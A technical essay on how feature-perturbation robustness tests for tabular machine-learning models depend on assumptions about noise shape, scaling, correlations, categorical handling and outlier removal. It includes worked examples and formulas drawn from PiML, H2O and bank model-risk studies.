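# How feature-perturbation robustness tests depend on assumed feature distributions, and what the alternatives are

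## What a feature-perturbation test assumes

A perturbation test changes a machine-learning model's input features and measures how its predictions or accuracy respond. The features are the columns of data the model reads. A lender's model might use income, age, existing debt and number of late payments to predict whether an applicant will repay. Model-risk teams in banks run these tests on models used in real decisions, and researchers run them to compare different kinds of model. A model whose output jumps when an input changes slightly is a concern because recorded inputs are never exactly right and future inputs will not match past ones.

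Whether a change is slight depends on the feature. A change of 100 is small for an annual income in dollars but absurdly large for a count of late payments. To call a change small, a tester must assume how each feature varies and how the features vary together. Two testers who make different assumptions can get different results for the same model.

### The test, step by step

A feature-perturbation test uses a trained model and rows of data that the model did not train on. For each row, the tester draws many random changes to the features, adds each one to the original row, and gets a new prediction from the model. The tester then summarises the results across all rows. The test requires no retraining and no access to the model's internals.

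The summary can take several forms, the simplest of which is lost accuracy. PiML's *Robustness*, a documentation page for a model-testing toolbox, describes a version that perturbs all the test rows, scores the new predictions against the recorded outcomes, and repeats this ten times to show how much the score varies.

Average movement of the prediction leaves the recorded outcomes out of it. Prakash R, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing robustness of machine learning models using covariate perturbations*, work in model risk management at the bank Wells Fargo. They perturb each row $K$ times (100 in their main example) and compute

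$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(\hat y_{ik}-\hat y_i)^2},$$

where $\hat y_i$ is the model's original prediction for row $i$ and $\hat y_{ik}$ its prediction after the $k$-th change. The average of this figure over all rows is the model's score.

Flip probability is the chance that a perturbation drawn from a stated distribution changes the predicted class. Scher and Trügler (2022), in *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations*, estimate it for a single row by drawing 10,000 perturbed copies and calculating the fraction that the model puts in a different class. They have in mind cases such as an insurer that wants to show a rejected customer that slightly different inputs would have led to the same decision. For a flip probability near 5%, the standard error is about 2 percentage points with 100 draws and about 0.2 percentage points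 with 10,000. An average over a large dataset needs fewer draws per row. Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019), in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, found that one draw per row was often accurate enough because the errors cancel.

The summaries can disagree. A prediction can change a lot without changing class, and flips can leave accuracy unchanged if some of them correct earlier mistakes.

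### Distributions, spread and rank

The feature distribution is how often each value or combination of values of the input features occurs. It consists of the marginal distribution of each feature, which is its distribution taken alone, and the dependence structure, which is how the features vary together, apart from their marginal distributions. Two towns can have the same marginal distributions of income and rent but different dependence structures if high earners pay the high rents in one town and income and rent are unrelated in the other. Correlation, a number between −1 and +1, is the usual summary of dependence, but it captures only the linear part.

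A feature's standard deviation measures its spread as the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. A value's quantile is its rank divided by the number of rows. PiML illustrates how much the two measures can differ with a column of ten values: 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 40, 40, 50. The mean is 14.6 and the standard deviation is about 19, which describe hardly any of the rows. The last 3 has quantile 0.7 and the first 40 has quantile 0.8, so moving up one rank raises the value by 37.

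### Five choices

Before sampling any perturbations, the tester has to choose the shape of the noise, its size for each feature, how changes in different features depend on each other, and the range of permitted values. The tester also has to decide whether to assume that the true label stays the same. Testers often accept software defaults for these choices and don't review them.

Most tests use Gaussian noise, which follows a bell curve. *Multi-Agent Debate* (2026), a study of anomaly detection in tables, for example, adds Gaussian noise to each numerical column in proportion to that column's standard deviation in the training data. Gaussian noise rarely produces large errors. If a prediction flips only when noise moves a feature at least four standard deviations in one direction, Gaussian noise will flip it about 3 times in 100,000. Laplace noise with the same standard deviation, which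 has a sharper peak and heavier tails, will flip it about 175 times. Real mistakes in tables often follow neither distribution. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) includes scaling errors, unit inconsistencies and swapped values among its tabular corruptions. A height entered in inches in a column meant for centimetres is always too small by a factor of 2.54. A model can pass a Gaussian test at any sensible budget (the number that sets how large the perturbations may be) and still fail on this kind of error.

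Wang and colleagues argue that the shape of the noise distribution doesn't have to be very exact. They say future perturbations usually can't be modeled accurately, and that it is enough for the noise to cover the changes one worries about, with a heavy-tailed distribution if large changes matter. In their experiments, a network trained on very heavy-tailed noise performed decently under uniform noise. This result, from images of handwritten digits, supports training with roughly specified noise to make a model more robust. It is much weaker evidence that a flip probability estimated with such noise is accurate.

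The size of the noise for each feature determines which columns the test really examines. A budget of 5% of a standard deviation on every column assumes that a date of birth copied from a passport is as doubtful as an income the applicant guessed. Too much noise on the reliable column makes the test report problems from errors that nobody makes, and too little on the doubtful one makes it miss a real weakness. The right size can also vary within a column. Scher and Trügler mention temperature sensors, whose noise may differ between high and low readings.

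A test also assumes how the noise in different features is related. Prakash R and colleagues give the example of inflation and unemployment. If one tends to fall when the other rises, independent noise will sometimes raise both, and the model then has to predict for an economy unlike any in its data. They therefore usually give the noise the same correlations as the data, although they accept independent noise at low perturbation budgets, where it distorts little. However, errors in features need not be correlated in the way their true values are. Height and weight are correlated across people, but misreading a tape measure doesn't make misreading a scale more likely.

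A test that ignores the range of permitted values produces impossible rows, such as a percentage above 100 or 1.2 late payments, and then scores the model on inputs that will never occur. Prakash R and colleagues clip out-of-range values to the smallest or largest value in the data and round whole-number features to the nearest integer. However, clipping also excludes values that are possible but have not occurred yet. Rounding removes any change smaller than 0.5, so a 5% budget on a count with a standard deviation of 1 would in practice never change the count. The Wells Fargo team had to increase the noise on such features to change their values.

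Nearly every test assumes that the true label, the outcome the model tries to predict, stays the same when the features change. PiML states this assumption explicitly. It is safe when the change represents an error in the record, because mistyping an applicant's income does not alter her ability to repay. But if the change represents a real event, such as an applicant losing a third of her income, the assumption is doubtful because she may now be a worse risk.

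Wang and colleagues set out three definitions of failure, each comparing the model's prediction for the perturbed row with something different: its original prediction ("prediction change"), the true label of the original row ("corrupted instance"), or the true label of the perturbed row ("error region"). Error region captures real mistakes, but testers usually cannot use it because they have no labels for perturbed rows. According to *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018), prediction change and error region coincide if the model was right on the original row and the perturbation does not change the true label, as when an altered image still looks the same to a person. *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018) adds a reference classifier and counts a changed prediction against the model only if the reference classifier's prediction stays the same. A person can serve as the reference for images,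 but it is hard to see who could do so for a row of figures about a borrower.

### When a correct response looks like fragility

Suppose a lender refuses anyone whose debt repayments exceed 40% of income, and a model has learned this rule perfectly. For an applicant at 39.5%, adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of one percentage point will flip the prediction in about 31% of draws. In each of those draws the perturbed applicant exceeds 40%, so refusal is the right answer. A tester who counts every flip as an error will wrongly penalize the model.

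Larger perturbation budgets make this misreading more likely. Prakash R and colleagues insist on small budgets for that reason. When an important feature changes a lot, a good model's predictions should change too, and a model whose predictions stay the same has probably missed something in the data. They concede that even at small budgets it is generally difficult to tell a model's legitimate sensitivity from instability. To help distinguish them, they look at how the model's average prediction changes along the feature. If the volatile region coincides with a step that makes sense, they attribute the volatility to sensitivity. They also prefer comparing models to judging one alone, because the average change in predictions under perturbation has no upper bound and so no obvious passing threshold.

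The opposite mistake is to assume a model is good because its predictions don't change. A classifier that gives every row the same answer has a flip probability of zero, and *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) uses this case to show that high robustness can go with high error. In *Noise-Response Calibration*, Khomiakov and Frellsen (2026) gave a language model tabular classification tasks, added increasing amounts of Gaussian noise to the numbers, and treated it as a warning sign if accuracy did not fall. Accuracy fell significantly on only 49 of 138 datasets. On clean data, the model tended to do worse on the datasets where noise had made no difference. Khomiakov and Frellsen suspect that it relied on memory or shortcuts there. Another possible explanation is that a model already close to guessing has little accuracy to lose.

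### The linear case

For a linear classifier the flip probability has an exact formula, and it shows how much can hang on dependence alone. Such a classifier computes a score $w\cdot x+b$, a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, and predicts one class if the score is positive and the other if it is negative. Add Gaussian noise with mean zero and covariance matrix $S$, the table that holds each feature's noise variance on its diagonal and the covariances between pairs of features elsewhere. The score then changes by $w$ times the noise. A weighted sum of jointly Gaussian variables is itself Gaussian, here with variance $w^{\top}Sw$, a step that Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform $\ell_p$ and Gaussian noise*, use in their analysis of linear classifiers. The prediction flips when this change is larger than the score and opposite in sign, so

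$$\text{flip probability}=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{|w\cdot x+b|}{\sqrt{w^{\top}Sw}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below $z$. A row exactly on the boundary gets one half.

*Probabilistically Robust Recourse* (Pawelczyk, Datta and colleagues, 2022) derives the same expression for the probability that a model still rejects a loan applicant who follows the bank's advice imprecisely. For example, the bank tells a rejected applicant to raise her salary by $500, and she raises it by $505 or $499.95. The paper assumes independent noise of equal size on every feature. For nonlinear models, it replaces $w$ with the local slope of the score, which makes the formula an approximation.

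Suppose two features have weights $w=(1,1)$, a row's score has size 1, and the noise on each feature has a standard deviation of 0.5. If the two noises have correlation $\rho$, then $w^{\top}Sw=0.25+0.25+2\rho(0.25)$.

| Correlation of the noise | $w^{\top}Sw$ | Standard deviation of the change in score | Flip probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.08% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 7.9% |
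| +0.8 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 14.6% |

All three lines use the same model, row and marginal noise distributions. They differ only in the assumed dependence, yet the flip probability varies by a factor of nearly 190. The two changes mostly cancel in the sum when their correlation is negative and add up when it is positive. If the weights were $(1,-1)$, the top and bottom results would swap. Independent noise is therefore not a neutral default, and no single correlation is the cautious choice for every model.

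The effects measured on real models so far are much smaller. On a Taiwanese credit-card dataset, at a 5% budget, Prakash R and colleagues found that correlated noise moved predictions 12 to 17% more than independent noise of the same size, and their three models ranked the same under both. Khomiakov and Frellsen also held each feature's noise variance fixed and saw little difference between correlated and independent noise, but they averaged over many datasets, so effects of opposite sign could cancel. Results for individual rows seem less settled. Scher and Trügler compared independent noise with noise from random covariance matrices and found that robustness for individual rows barely changed on one dataset but changed visibly on another. However, their random matrices changed the size of the noise on each feature as well as the dependence between features.

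### Where the distribution could come from

The people who build these tests disagree about where the perturbation's distribution should come from. Most often, they take it from the spread of the data, using either raw perturbation, which adds random noise whose size is a fixed fraction of a feature's standard deviation, or quantile perturbation, which shifts a value's rank. Standardisation, which subtracts a feature's mean and divides by its standard deviation, puts the data on a scale set by that spread before any test begins. Researchers who worry about deliberate attacks do without a distribution and search for the worst change within a distance limit, a bound on how far the perturbed row may lie from the original. Others want an error model, a probability distribution for the errors or natural variation known to affect a measured feature. Where people can deliberately alter their own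 features, as in fraud or credit, domain constraints (rules from the subject matter that a valid row must satisfy) and the cost of each change may matter more than spread. Researchers who mainly worry that next year's applicants will differ from this year's want to perturb the whole distribution of inputs, because noise on single rows doesn't test for that kind of change.

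## Scaling the noise to the spread of the data

Most testers scale the noise to each feature's spread because they can calculate it from the dataset alone, without a measurement study or a subject expert. Dividing by the standard deviation also puts features with different units on one scale, so a single noise level, such as 5% of a standard deviation, can apply to both incomes in dollars and ages in years.

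### The case for the default

Software can run such a test on almost any table and any model. *PiML Toolbox for Interpretable Machine Learning Model Development and Diagnostics* (2023) includes it among diagnostics for any model trained on labelled examples. H2O Model Validation, a testing product from H2O.ai, chooses the kind of noise from each column's type. The company presents the test as a way to find problems before deployment, while a team can still clean the data or switch models. TrustworthyMLR's *robustness_score* (2026), an R function, needs only a table of numbers and a way to get predictions. By default it adds Gaussian noise scaled to 5% of each feature's standard deviation, repeats this ten times and returns one score between 0 and 1.

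The test also compares models on equal terms, because it applies the same noise to every model and the size of the noise isn't set with a particular model in mind. This helps when choosing between models that do about equally well on clean data. *Intervention Efficiency and Perturbation Validation Framework* (2025) uses feature noise to choose between models on small clinical datasets. It adds the noise only to the validation data, the rows set aside for choosing a model.

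The best evidence for the default concerns benign overfitting, in which a model fits its training data perfectly, noise included, and still predicts well on test data. *Model Validation Practice in Banking* (2024) gives this as the reason for banks to test with small input noise. Cui, Sudjianto and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Robustness of Gradient-Boosted Decision Trees through One-Hot Encoding and Regularization*, studied it on California house prices, using models that add up many small decision trees. When each new tree had a small weight, the error on clean test data did not start to rise as the models grew more complex. With added noise of 5% of each feature's standard deviation, the error again followed the familiar U-shape, falling with complexity at first and then rising.

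They also worked out where the extra error comes from. Such a model's prediction is $\Phi(x)^{\top}\hat\beta$, where $\Phi(x)$ records which leaf (end point) of each tree the row lands in and $\hat\beta$ holds the value each leaf contributes. Suppose noise changes $\Phi(x)$ by $\Delta\Phi$, which has mean zero and is independent of $\Phi(x)$. The expected squared error then rises by

$$E\big[(\Delta\Phi^{\top}\hat\beta)^2\big].$$

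This term is large for a jagged model, in which neighbouring leaves contribute very different values. The independence assumption isn't quite true, but Cui and colleagues found that the formula came close to the error they measured directly.

This is a good argument for using data-scaled noise to find jagged models, since noise used for that purpose doesn't have to resemble any real error. But it isn't evidence that the simpler models would have predicted next year's house prices better, because the extra error came from noise that the researchers added.

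### Raw noise

Raw perturbation replaces row $i$'s value of feature $j$ with

$$\tilde x_{ij}=x_{ij}+b\,\sigma_j\,\varepsilon_{ij},\qquad \varepsilon_{ij}\sim N(0,1),$$

where $b$ is the budget and $\sigma_j$ the feature's standard deviation. In PiML's version the draws $\varepsilon_{ij}$ are independent. At a 5% budget, 99.7% of them move a value by less than 15% of a standard deviation. Leaving out $\sigma_j$ shows what it does. In safeai, a Python package, the user enters the noise as a plain standard deviation. Unless someone has rescaled the columns first, noise of 0.1 is nothing to an income in dollars and a great deal to an interest rate written as 0.04.

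The formula assumes that the standard deviation is a fair measure of a small change and that the same absolute noise suits every value in the column. Both assumptions fail for PiML's column of 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 40, 40 and 50. Its standard deviation is about 19, so a 10% budget gives noise with a standard deviation of about 1.9, which is 63% of the value 3 but only 4% of the value 50. About 6% of draws turn a 3 negative, and about 30% turn the 1 negative. Negative values are impossible if the column holds counts.

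PiML's developers warn that raw noise may be unsuitable for skewed features with a long tail, because the standard deviation becomes unstable and a sensible noise size is hard to choose. If the largest of the ten values were 500 instead of 50, the standard deviation would be about 148, and the noise on every other row would be nearly eight times as large. They also warn about discrete features, where noise can produce a 1.2 in a column of whole numbers. *Settings*, H2O's guide to the test's options, gives both warnings with the same example. Both tools still carried the warnings in 2026, and PiML still used raw noise by default. *RobustnessDiagnosis*, a similar test from ValidMind, cautions more broadly that Gaussian noise might not represent real perturbations and that the thresholds for passing are somewhat arbitrary.

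Rounding and clipping remove impossible values but distort the test in other ways. Prakash R and colleagues round whole-number features to avoid penalising a model for how it behaves at fractional values, which cannot occur. However, rounding also cancels small changes. For a count with a standard deviation of 1, any change that remains is at least one standard deviation.

Clipping to the observed range weakens the noise at the extremes, where predictions are often least reliable. For the row with the highest income, half of the draws would raise the income further, and clipping returns them to the original value.

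### Noise that follows the correlations

Correlated noise addresses the unrealistic combinations that independent draws produce. Prakash R and colleagues keep the sizes $b\,\sigma_j$ but draw the noise for all $p$ numerical features of a row together:

$$(\varepsilon_{i1},\dots,\varepsilon_{ip})\sim N(0,\hat P).$$

Here $\hat P$ is the table of Pearson (linear) correlations between every pair of features in the data. The method also preserves exact sums. If total debt always equals card debt plus mortgage debt in the data, the noise added to the total equals the sum of the noise added to its parts, before any rounding or clipping. Independent noise breaks the sum in almost every draw.

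The Wells Fargo team acknowledge that this method assumes mostly linear associations. Suppose savings rise with age until retirement and fall afterwards. The correlation between them could be near zero, and the method would then treat age and savings as unrelated. If the correlation were positive overall, the noise would tend to raise age and savings together, even for an 80-year-old. Similarly, if a table holds debt, income and the ratio of debt to income, the ratio will be wrong in some perturbed rows, because division isn't a linear relationship.

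### Shifting ranks instead of values

Quantile perturbation does without the standard deviation. It finds a value's quantile, shifts it at random, and looks up the value at the new quantile:

$$\tilde x=\hat F^{-1}\big(\hat F(x)+u\big),\qquad u\sim U(-\lambda/2,\ \lambda/2).$$

$\hat F(x)$ is the quantile of $x$ in the data, $\hat F^{-1}$ turns a quantile back into the nearest available value, and $\lambda$ is the perturbation size. The shift $u$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between its limits.

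PiML's developers offer this as the solution to both problems they warn about, and in one sense it is. Every perturbed value already occurs in the column, so a 1.2 or a negative count cannot appear. A very large maximum does no harm either, because changing the 50 to 500 leaves all the ranks unchanged.

However, ranks don't show how far apart values are. In PiML's worked example, a shift of 0.12 moves the last 3 from quantile 0.7 to 0.82. The nearest available quantile is 0.8, so the 3 becomes a 40. Raw noise at a 10% budget would essentially never turn a 3 into a 40.

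A shift of 0.12 requires a perturbation size of at least 0.24. At exactly 0.24, the last 3 becomes a 40 in about 29% of draws. The other two 3s cannot reach 40 because PiML's table gives them lower quantiles, so identical values are tested differently. At a size of 0.1, nothing in the column changes because no shift is large enough to reach the next rank. A larger table doesn't prevent these jumps. With 10,000 rows in the same proportions, one in six of the 3s could become a 40 even at a size of 0.1.

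In a smooth column, the rank shift changes values more where data are sparse. On a Gaussian feature, moving from quantile 0.50 to 0.55 raises the value by 0.13 standard deviations, but moving from 0.94 to 0.99 raises it by 0.77. The scheme thus assumes that unusual values are less certain than common ones. This may be true of incomes that people estimate for themselves, but probably not of salaries from payroll records, which are as exact for a director as for a clerk. As PiML describes it, the scheme also shifts each feature separately, so it does not preserve the relationships between features that correlated noise keeps.

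### Noise that follows the local spread

Adaptive perturbation aims for smaller noise in crowded parts of a column without the jumps between ranks. Prakash R and colleagues sort a feature's values into quantile bins, which hold roughly equal numbers of rows, and calculate the standard deviation within each bin. They smooth these figures with a rolling mean across bins to get a local spread $s_q$ for bin $q$. In the raw formula they then replace $\sigma_j$ with

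$$\tilde\sigma_{ij}=\frac{s_q}{\min(\max_q s_q,\ \sigma_j)}\,\sigma_j .$$

If no bin has a larger spread than the whole feature, the sparsest bin gets the full raw noise and the others get proportionally less. If any bin does have a larger spread, each bin gets noise scaled to its own spread. When a feature is evenly spread, the scheme is the same as adding raw noise.

Suppose we split PiML's ten values into two bins, one for the seven values up to 3 and one for the three high values, without smoothing. At a 10% budget, the low values get noise of size 0.28 and the high values get noise of size 1.9. The noise on a 3 is now 9% of its value instead of 63%, which is too small to turn it into a 40.

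The result depends on the bins, though. If the boundary moves so that the 3s share a bin with the 40s and the 50, their noise rises to 2.0, slightly more than under the raw scheme. Smoothing reduces this effect but adds another setting to choose. If every value in a bin is the same, its spread is zero, so its rows get no noise unless smoothing brings in spread from neighbouring bins. Many columns in lending data, such as counts of late payments, are mostly zeros. A zero that should have been a 2 is an important error in these columns, and adaptive noise would rarely produce it.

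Like rank shifting, the scheme assumes that values are more exact where they are common. It is also gentler overall. In the Wells Fargo team's credit example, adaptive noise with a 5% budget moved predictions about 70% less than raw noise with the same budget. Results at 5% therefore cannot be compared directly between the two schemes.

### Categories

None of these formulas applies to a column such as marital status, which has no standard deviation and no order. Some testers leave such columns unchanged, which weakens the claim that the test runs on any table. Khomiakov and Frellsen added noise only to numerical features, and dropped 32 of their 222 classification datasets because too few features were numerical.

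For categorical features, PiML and H2O redraw each row's category with probability $p$, choosing the new category at random in proportion to how common each one is. In PiML's example, $p=0.3$ and the three categories have shares of 30%, 30% and 40%. Since a redraw can return the original category, only about 20% of rows change.

Redrawing keeps the overall shares about the same, but it changes rows in rare categories more often than rows in common ones. Suppose 95% of applicants are employees and 5% are self-employed. With $p=0.3$, the tool turns 28.5% of the self-employed into employees and only 1.5% of employees into self-employed. Because so few employees change, a weakness in how the model treats them could easily go unnoticed.

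Redrawing also has no notion of a small change. Prakash R and colleagues point out that going from foggy to rainy weather is a smaller step than going from foggy to sunny, and that changing the season without changing the temperature makes an odd row. They consider it less prudent to perturb categories at all. For cases where a tester must, they define a pseudo-distance between categories $l$ and $m$ of a feature,

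$$d(l,m)=|\bar y_l-\bar y_m|,$$

where $\bar y_l$ is the average outcome among rows in category $l$. They rescale the distances so that the largest within each feature is 1, and add them up across the categorical features. A perturbed row may take any combination of categories that occurs in the training data and lies within a total distance of $b$ times the number of categorical features. This rules out contradictions such as a Sunday that is also a working day, unless the training data contain one.

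In their credit data, 23.5% of customers with a university education defaulted, compared with 25.6% of those who stopped at high school and 19.7% of those with a graduate degree. University therefore counts as closer to high school than to graduate school. Married customers and those in the "others" category, which may include divorced and separated people, count as nearly identical because they default at nearly the same rate. The team acknowledge that these distances may miss the true closeness between categories, which an expert might judge better.

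A more serious problem is that the method uses the outcome to define which changes are small. It prefers swaps between groups that default at similar rates, and these are the swaps that should change a model's prediction least, so the method itself produces some of the stability it finds. It also handles features with two categories badly, because the only possible change has distance 1. With three categorical features and the 20% budget of the team's main example, the limit is 0.6, so by the published formula the test could never change a customer's sex.

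Tables that mix numbers and categories also weaken the claim that models are tested on equal terms. In PiML, one perturbation size controls the changes to both. At 0.1, raw noise is 10% of a standard deviation, a rank shifts by at most 5% of the rows, and the tool redraws the category of one row in ten. These are not equal amounts of change in any obvious sense. All models face the same mixture, but a model that relies on categories faces a harder or easier test than one that relies on numbers. In the Wells Fargo example, a neural network was the least stable of three models when categories changed too, but not when only the numbers did. *Metrics*, H2O's guide to the test's results, describes a chart of the average perturbation of each feature, which would at least let a user notice an imbalance.

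### Do small budgets make the choice harmless?

Prakash R and colleagues reply that most of these choices matter little if the budget is small. They are mostly right about the realism of the data as a whole. Independent raw noise with budget $b$ divides every correlation between features by $1+b^2$, which lowers each correlation by about 0.25% at a 5% budget and by only about 8% at a 30% budget. The shape of the noise also matters little if the model is smooth. A smooth model is nearly linear over a short enough distance, and the root-mean-square movement of a linear model's prediction depends only on the variances and correlations of the noise, so Gaussian and uniform noise that match in both would give the same result.

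A small budget keeps the perturbed rows plausible, but it does not make the assumptions neutral, because the correlations of the noise and its size on one feature relative to another matter just as much as they do at a large budget. For the linear classifier with weights of $(1,1)$, noise with a correlation of +0.8 moves the score three times as far as noise with a correlation of −0.8. Halving the budget halves both movements, so the ratio stays at three.

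The Wells Fargo team allow one exception, for highly correlated features. For example, an account's balances on two consecutive days might have a correlation of 0.999. Independent noise at a 5% budget lowers the correlation only to about 0.997, but it nearly doubles the typical gap between the two balances, so a model that uses the day-to-day change receives inputs quite unlike its training data. The team call such cases rare among the features of a model, although their own credit data, with six months of bills and payments for each customer, are an example.

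Skewed and discrete features are a problem at any budget the tools commonly use. For PiML's ten values, even a 5% budget adds noise about a third as large as the value 3. A smaller budget makes changes to a count or category less frequent but not smaller, because these features can only change by a whole step.

The reply also depends on testers keeping the noise small, and the software doesn't require this. *plot_robustness*, an R function that charts how performance falls as noise grows, goes up to 30% of a standard deviation by default. PiML's example on credit data includes a run at 20%. H2O accepts any size up to 1.

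## How standardisation and outlier removal carry the same assumptions

Many teams standardise their features and delete outliers before running a perturbation test. The scaling determines how many dollars or years a perturbation of 0.1 stands for in each column, and the outlier rule determines which rows are used to calculate that scaling. Adding noise of 0.1 to every column therefore depends on both steps, even though it seems to require no knowledge of the data.

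### Converting scaled noise into original units

Standardisation turns a value $x$ into $z=(x-\mu)/\sigma$, where $\mu$ is the feature's mean and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. If a tester adds noise $b\,\varepsilon$ to $z$ and converts the result back, the value becomes

$$\mu+\sigma(z+b\,\varepsilon)=x+b\,\sigma\,\varepsilon .$$

Adding noise of 0.1 to standardised inputs is the same test as adding noise of 10% of each feature's standard deviation to the original inputs.

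The conversion is similar for other scaling methods. *The choice of scaling technique matters for classification performance* (de Amorim, Cavalcanti and Cruz, 2022) writes the most common ones as $(x-T)/S$, where $T$ shifts the data and $S$ stretches or shrinks them. Noise of size $b$ after scaling is therefore $bS$ in the original unit, whatever $T$ is. The table applies this to PiML's column of 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 40, 40 and 50, and includes some less common methods from *The Impact of Feature Scaling In Machine Learning* (Pinheiro, de Oliveira and colleagues, 2025).

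| Scaling method | Divisor $S$ | $S$ for the ten values | What 0.1 means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standardisation | Standard deviation | 19.0 | 1.9 |
| Min-max | Largest value minus smallest | 49 | 4.9 |
| Maximum absolute | Largest absolute value | 50 | 5.0 |
| Robust | Interquartile range | 28.75 or 38 | 2.9 or 3.8 |
| Pareto | Square root of the standard deviation | 4.4 | 0.44 |
| Decimal | Power of ten that brings every value below 1 | 100 | 10 |

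The interquartile range is the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. It has two values here because programs calculate percentiles differently in small samples. Robust scaling gives more noise than standardisation on this column, even though it is meant to keep outliers from affecting the scale. High values affect the interquartile range once they make up a quarter or more of the rows, and here they make up three in ten. If one of the 40s were a 3, the interquartile range would drop to 1 and a noise setting of 0.1 would mean 0.1 units.

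With Pareto scaling, the size of the noise depends on the unit of measurement. If incomes have a standard deviation of $20,000 and are recorded in dollars, noise of 0.1 after scaling equals about $14. If the same incomes are recorded in cents, it equals about $1.41.

Scaling by rank, unlike standardisation, doesn't divide every value by the same number. If the scaled values run from 0 to 1, adding 0.1 moves a value up past a tenth of the rows, as in quantile perturbation. Some programs then convert the ranks to a standard Gaussian distribution. If the logarithms of incomes are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, adding 0.1 after this conversion raises every income by about 10.5%, whether it is $30,000 or $300,000. After standardisation, adding 0.1 would raise both incomes by the same number of dollars.

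For any smooth scaling function $f$, adding small noise of size $b$ to the scaled value is equivalent to changing the original value by about $b/|f'(x)|$, so the change is largest where $f$ is flattest. One of the twelve methods that Pinheiro and colleagues compare is $\tfrac12[\tanh(0.01z)+1]$, which maps nearly all data into a narrow band around 0.5. Starting from the mean, a change of 0.1 on that scale corresponds to about 20 standard deviations, or 385 units for the ten values.

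### When scaling changes the model too

Pinheiro and colleagues tested their scaling methods with 14 algorithms on 16 datasets. Random forests and boosted trees performed about equally well whichever method was used, but the performance of logistic regression, support vector machines and neural networks varied a lot. de Amorim and colleagues compared five scaling methods, using 20 classifiers and 82 datasets. The difference between the best and worst method was statistically significant in most cases, and a poor choice could be worse than no scaling.

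Scaling matters for a perturbation test that adds noise afterwards, even when the model is tree-based. It doesn't affect the model's accuracy, because a tree only compares values with thresholds, and the thresholds move with the data. But the same forest would be tested with noise of 1.9 units under standardisation and 4.9 under min-max scaling. For a neural network, scaling changes both the model and the noise, so a better score could mean a more stable network or just a smaller perturbation.

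Readers often can't check which scaling method a paper used. De Amorim and colleagues estimate that only 16 of the 50 most cited classification papers since 2018 that used a popular data repository mentioned scaling. They think the other 34 probably scaled their data without saying so. Readers who don't know the method and its divisors can't convert a reported noise level into original units such as dollars or years.

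### What standardisation needs

Standardisation works on any column whose standard deviation is finite and not zero, whether or not the data are Gaussian. It keeps the shape of the data, so the ten standardised values still form a low cluster, between −0.72 and −0.61, and a high one, between 1.34 and 1.86.

Standardisation needs a mean and a spread that describe the rows. Numerical codes such as postcodes have no meaningful mean or spread. A few extreme values can also distort the scaling of an otherwise well-behaved column. De Amorim and colleagues illustrate this with 975 values drawn around 50, with a standard deviation of 2, and 25 more near 100. The extra values raise the standard deviation to about 8. Noise of 0.1 on the standardised scale then equals 0.8 original units instead of 0.2 for all 1,000 rows, including the 975 without extreme values.

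People assume normality when they read a standardised value as a probability. In a Gaussian column, only one value in 370 lies more than three standard deviations from the mean, so a standardised value of 3 looks suspicious. In the lognormal income column, about one value in 55 lies that far out. Many outlier rules also assume normality. According to *Detection of outliers in measurements* (Bruno and Svoronos, 2012), the two methods analysts use most often on measured data, the Q-test and Chauvenet's criterion, both assume a Gaussian population.

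### Three outlier rules

The three-standard-deviation rule removes any value more than three standard deviations from the mean. It suits a large Gaussian column with a few stray values. It removes none of the ten values, because no value in a column of ten can be more than three standard deviations from the mean.

To see why, suppose one value lies a distance $d$ above the mean of $n$ values. The other $n-1$ values must then lie below the mean by $d$ in total. Their squared distances add up to at least $d^2/(n-1)$, which happens when they are all equal. The sample standard deviation $s$ therefore satisfies

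$$(n-1)s^2\ \ge\ d^2+\frac{d^2}{n-1},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d}{s}\ \le\ \frac{n-1}{\sqrt n}.$$

For ten values, the limit is 2.85. Replacing the 50 with a million would not get it removed, because the million would also raise the standard deviation. Iglewicz and Hoaglin (1993), in *How to Detect and Handle Outliers*, credit this limit to a 1988 paper by Shiffler and advise against the rule, especially for small datasets.

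More rows don't necessarily help. In a dataset of any size, at most 10% of the rows can lie three or more standard deviations above the mean. If more than 10% of the rows have high values, they raise the standard deviation so much that the rule cannot remove them all. With 10,000 rows in the same proportions as the ten values, the 50s would still be 1.9 standard deviations from the mean.

The boxplot rule uses quartiles instead. It removes values more than 1.5 interquartile ranges below the 25th percentile or above the 75th. For the ten values, the upper limit is 74 or 97, depending on how the program calculates percentiles, so the rule again removes nothing. Iglewicz and Hoaglin present it as a way to find values to investigate, because it often flags good data. In samples from a Gaussian distribution, it flags at least one value in 36.5% of samples of 50 values and 52.3% of samples of 100.

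The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the median of the values' distances from their median. In a large Gaussian sample, 1.4826 times the MAD equals the standard deviation, and the MAD rule removes values more than three times this scaled MAD from the median. The ten values have a median of 3 and a MAD of 1, so the rule removes those above 7.4, which are 40, 40 and 50. Iglewicz and Hoaglin use an equivalent formula with a cut-off of 3.5, which removes the same three values.

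Nearly half the values in a column can be extreme without distorting the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is useful if those values are errors. But the MAD rule's cutoffs are based on the spread of the half of the values closest to the median, and they sit at equal distances above and below it. In a skewed column, the rule therefore removes more values than either of the other two.

| Rule | Share removed, Gaussian column | Share removed, lognormal column | Lognormal standard deviation afterwards, compared with before |
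|---|---|---|---|
| Three standard deviations | 0.3% | 1.8% | 65% |
| Boxplot | 0.7% | 7.8% | 43% |
| MAD, cut-off 3 | 0.3% | 9.7% | 39% |

These figures are for very large columns, and the lognormal one is the income column described above. None of the incomes is an error. Iglewicz and Hoaglin warn that people who assume lognormal data are normal will typically find apparent outliers. Taking logarithms first solves the problem for this column, because the logarithms are Gaussian. But the MAD rule still removes the three high values among the ten after taking logarithms, because they form a separate cluster instead of a long tail.

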